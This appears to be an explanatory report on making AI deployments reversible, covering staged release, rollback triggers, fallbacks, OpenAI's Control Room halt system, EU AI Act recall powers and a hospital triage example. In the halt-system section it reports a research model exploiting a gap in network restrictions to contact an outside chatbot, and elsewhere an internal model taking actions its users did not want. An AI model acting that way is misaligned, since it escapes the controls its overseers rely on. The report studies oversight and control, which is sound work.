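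In *Reversible Experiments*, Bergen (2015) asks what it would take to end an experiment with nuclear energy. He defines a technology as reversible if people can stop developing and using it, and can undo its undesirable consequences. He applies both conditions to geological disposal, the burial of highly radioactive waste deep underground, and concludes that it meets neither.

Burial fails the first test because of lock-in. Regulations, test sites, methods of assessing risk and official commitments have built up around it, and each makes the others harder to abandon. Bergen points out that lock-in can happen before anyone has used a technology much. An organisation could likewise lock itself into AI by cutting staff before the system arrives.

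It fails the second because burial contains the waste without making it harmless, and would make the waste hard to recover if someone found a way to neutralise it. Current plans allow retrieval at first, possibly for a century, but retrieval gets harder as workers fill the tunnels and practically ends when they seal the site. Yet reasons to retrieve the waste, such as a leak or a better treatment, become more likely with time.

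Bergen's standard is demanding, and meeting it can make a technology less safe. A repository needs guards and maintenance for as long as it stays open, and planners chose burial to avoid that need. AI providers face a smaller version of this problem, because they have to keep a model's old weights to be able to restore it, and someone could steal those weights.

### Measures for AI

Six measures can help keep an AI deployment reversible. They help much more with stopping new use than with the other two levels of reversal.

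| Measure | Stopping new use | Retrieving copies | Undoing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The provider cancels the next stage | Fewer copies are out, if it distributes any | Fewer people need help |
| Limited access | The provider closes known accounts | Possible only if no recipient has passed the files on | The provider knows whom to warn |
| Triggers fixed in advance | People decide sooner | No help | Less harm builds up |
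| Tested fallback | Users can afford to stop | No help | No help |
| Ability to change supplier | Users can afford to stop | No help | No help |
| Halt system | Output ends within seconds or minutes | No help | No help |

In a staged release, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users, checks the results and enlarges the share in steps. If 1% of a model's 100 million daily users have a faulty version for five days, the total exposure is about 14,000 user-years, compared with 1.4 million if everyone had it. This only limits the harm if the checks can detect the fault. OpenAI's small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update did not reveal the problem because it measured whether people liked the answers.

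Limited access means restricting who can use a model or what they can do with it. This works well while the provider keeps the weights. If the provider sends the weights to selected users, it depends on every one of them to keep the files private. Meta released LLaMA to researchers, and the weights leaked about a week later.

Providers and users can also limit what a model may do on its own. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose that AI systems should never have authority over decisions that are very costly to reverse, directly control critical resources such as weapons, or expand their own powers without outside approval. This is the only measure here aimed mainly at the third level, since it tries to prevent effects that nobody could undo. If each of *N* independent actions has a probability *p* of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at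 least one such loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of an error, a system that takes 100,000 actions a day has about a 10% chance of at least one error on the first day and a 95% chance within a month. A low error rate is therefore not very reassuring when a system acts very often. Shu and Wei also offer a theorem that their limits keep people in control, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. The limits require people to know which decisions are irreversible, and with a new technology people may find out too late.

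#### Triggers and fallbacks

A rollback trigger is a rule, written before release, that a certain measurement will lead to a certain action. Without one, people have to decide under pressure, and they may explain away a bad result because they want to keep the product. Triggers are easiest to write for technical faults, because a program can easily count failed requests but not people who received bad advice. On 9 July 2025 OpenAI released a faulty code change that made many requests to one of its models fail. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* reports that the company rolled the change back, and that disruption lasted about 20 minutes for that model and 35 minutes for ChatGPT's search.

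Triggers for dangerous capabilities are even harder to apply. If a model reaches a critical level of risk, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. For hacking, one sign of that level is that a model devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts suspected OpenAI's models had already crossed the company's own limits. Unless a trigger has an agreed test and someone other than the product's developers interprets the result, people will argue about whether the trigger has been met.

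The rules should also cover putting a withdrawn model back into use. Before redeploying an internal model that had taken actions its users did not want, OpenAI added new monitoring and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. This usefully tests whether a fix works on known faults, but it can't show how the model will behave in new situations.

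A fallback is another way of doing the work, such as a second model, simpler software or people. It needs to be independent of whatever might fail. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services were affected by an outage that lasted more than four hours. A customer using one OpenAI model as the backup for another would have lost both. OpenAI caused the outage itself while installing new monitoring tools meant to make its services more reliable.

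Changing supplier requires more than a second contract, as the Pentagon found when it replaced Claude. An organisation can prepare by keeping its own prompts and tests, getting a second model approved in advance, and regularly sending that model a small share of real work. It should also reserve capacity with the second supplier, because many customers may want to switch in the same week.

#### Halt systems

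OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system OpenAI built to halt jobs that run models on its research computers. When a person or monitoring program flags a job to be stopped, the job's identification number goes to Control Room. The software running the model checks whether the job still has permission before producing more output, and refuses if it doesn't. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains that stopping a job takes up to 35 seconds because the software checks a temporarily stored copy of the permissions. OpenAI wants to make it immediate.

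Even in 35 seconds, a job running 1,000 copies of an agent can take 7,000 more actions if each copy acts every five seconds. But the time before anyone orders a halt usually matters more. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A working halt system would have prevented most of that delay, but it could not have recalled messages the model had already sent.

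Control Room also stops all the jobs it covers if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. This suits a laboratory, where a stopped experiment rarely hurts anyone. In an ambulance dispatch centre with the same design, a fault in the switch would cause an emergency unless staff could take over at once. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements for taking models offline.

### What European law requires

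The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal and recall much as product safety law does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall applies once the system has reached deployers, the people or organisations that use AI for more than private purposes. It is any measure that aims to return the system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it.

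Both definitions apply to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or medical tool. A different part of the Act sets out the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the large models on which others build such systems. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider restrict access to a model, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and it can make any safety commitments offered there legally binding.

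The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, but it can also demand information, test models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

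A regulator with the power to act may still be slow to use it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. When national authorities ask the office to act on an AI system it supervises directly, it has up to four months just to tell them whether it will.

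Other duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for triaging emergency patients. The original Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires their providers to include a way of stopping them safely, and to correct, disable, withdraw or recall any that break the rules. Organisations that use these systems must monitor them, suspend use if they see a serious risk, and keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

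These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The postponement did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

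No provider can fully recall weights that people have downloaded. But the Act defines a recall by its aim, so asking users to delete their copies might count as a recall even if nobody complied. The definition also leaves out people who run a system privately at home.

The July amendments take this problem into account in one area, their ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent. The ban covers general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. When users get round the safeguards, providers must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable for their method of release, "such as open-source releases". This avoids requiring the impossible, but a provider that gives up control may then have less to correct. The law would be more consistent if it required stronger safeguards before such a release.

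The EU has stricter rules on how financial firms prepare to stop using an outside IT service. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar firms to have an exit plan for every such service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and work to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan. Its contract must oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period.

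A hosted AI model would normally count as such a service. But firms in the Bank of England's survey called only 16% of their AI uses highly important, so if EU firms are similar, most of their uses may not need an exit plan. A transition period also does not help when a government orders the supplier to stop the same evening, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. A good plan therefore has to cover both a sudden exit and an orderly one over months.

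### What it costs, and who pays

Small releases delay the benefits of a technology and may also delay evidence about its harms. A delay of a few days is enough to catch obvious faults. A short trial would miss a harm like rofecoxib's, which was a small increase in a common illness, so a provider could keep a small random group on the old version for longer and compare them with users of the new one. That group would go without any benefits of the new version during the comparison. This is worth doing for a model that gives medical advice, but probably not for one that suggests recipes.

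Spare capacity costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a backup costs €200,000 a year, and suddenly losing the main supplier would cost a firm €3 million without the backup and €500,000 with it. The backup saves €2.5 million if the supplier fails, so it is worth buying if the chance of failure exceeds 8% a year. Firms can make at least a rough estimate of what flexibility is worth for outages and sudden withdrawals, because these have happened before. Croy's objection that nobody can price flexibility in advance still holds for unknown harms.

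A manager under pressure to cut costs may still see the backup as waste. Shu and Wei expect this pressure to gradually weaken limits on AI, as organisations try to save on human review and delay. A legal duty to keep a tested exit plan helps, because a bank that would keep one anyway then has no higher costs than a rival that would rather skip it.

Competition between AI developers creates a similar difficulty. OpenAI has said that pausing training hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal for common thresholds at which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. OpenAI left open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it. Agreements between competitors also carry legal risks. According to TechSpot,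 the support of OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives for slower development has already contributed to an antitrust lawsuit. Government rules would avoid the antitrust problem, but they would bind only developers within their jurisdiction.

Competition is a weaker excuse for organisations that use AI. A bank doesn't fall behind its rivals by keeping logs or testing a backup, and it may get a better price from its supplier if it can credibly threaten to leave.

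The hardest objection is that whoever can switch off a model can put pressure on everyone who depends on it, and a government might use that power against a company it dislikes. Requiring long deliberation before a shutdown would make the power harder to abuse but useless in an emergency. Making urgent halts temporary would reduce this conflict. For example, an official could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after two weeks unless a court confirmed it on published grounds. A two-week halt can still do a lot of damage to a small company, so the law would also need to provide compensation for mistaken orders.

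Users can protect themselves by running their own copy of an open-weight model. A hospital that does this can still stop using the model at any time, but it has to watch for warnings and install corrections itself.

### A hospital that wants to be able to stop

Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day and buys an AI tool that reads their symptoms and vital signs and suggests how urgently each needs a doctor. The vendor built the tool on a language model that another company hosts. Switching the tool off takes a minute, but patients keep arriving. About 36 patients would arrive, on average, during an outage as long as OpenAI's in December 2024, and more would arrive at a busy time of day.

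To be able to stop, the hospital has to keep:

- enough nurses on duty who can triage patients without the tool, and regular practice for them, since the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that even experienced doctors may do worse unaided after getting used to AI
- a triage procedure on paper, in case the computer network fails too
- a list of other systems that use the tool's results, such as software for assigning beds
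- someone on every shift who may switch the tool off without asking a manager or the vendor
- a measure of errors that doesn't come from the tool, with a threshold for suspending use
- a record of each patient's data, the tool's suggestion, the nurse's decision and the version of both the tool and the underlying model
- a contract that gives notice of changes to the model, the right to return to an earlier version for a time, data that another vendor's software can read, and a transition period.

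Keeping nurses in practice is fairly cheap. If they triage a tenth of patients without the tool and take four minutes longer over each, this adds about 490 hours a year, or just under €20,000 at €40 an hour. Staffing costs more, because keeping one extra nurse on duty day and night takes about five full-time nurses. If the hospital bought the tool to avoid employing those nurses, keeping them so that it can stop using the tool may cost as much as the tool was supposed to save. The hospital should work out these costs before buying.

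The hospital must also choose a threshold for suspending the tool, and a lower one catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the tool or the nurses rate 100 patients a day as low urgency, and that with ordinary triage two in every 1,000 of these turn out to be critically ill, or an average of six in a 30-day month. A faulty update doubles the rate to 12. If the hospital suspends the tool whenever it counts at least 12 cases in a month, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every four years. But it will catch the faulty update in only 54% of months, so the fault will last about two months on average and harm about 11 extra patients. A threshold of 10 would catch it in 76% of months but cause a false alarm about once a year. The lower threshold is practical only if the hospital can easily suspend the tool, which depends on the nurses it has kept.

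After switching the tool off, staff can use the records to find patients the faulty version rated as low urgency. They can call those who went home in the past day or two and ask some to return. For most of the others, any harm will already have happened, and the records can only help the hospital explain what went wrong and decide whom to compensate.
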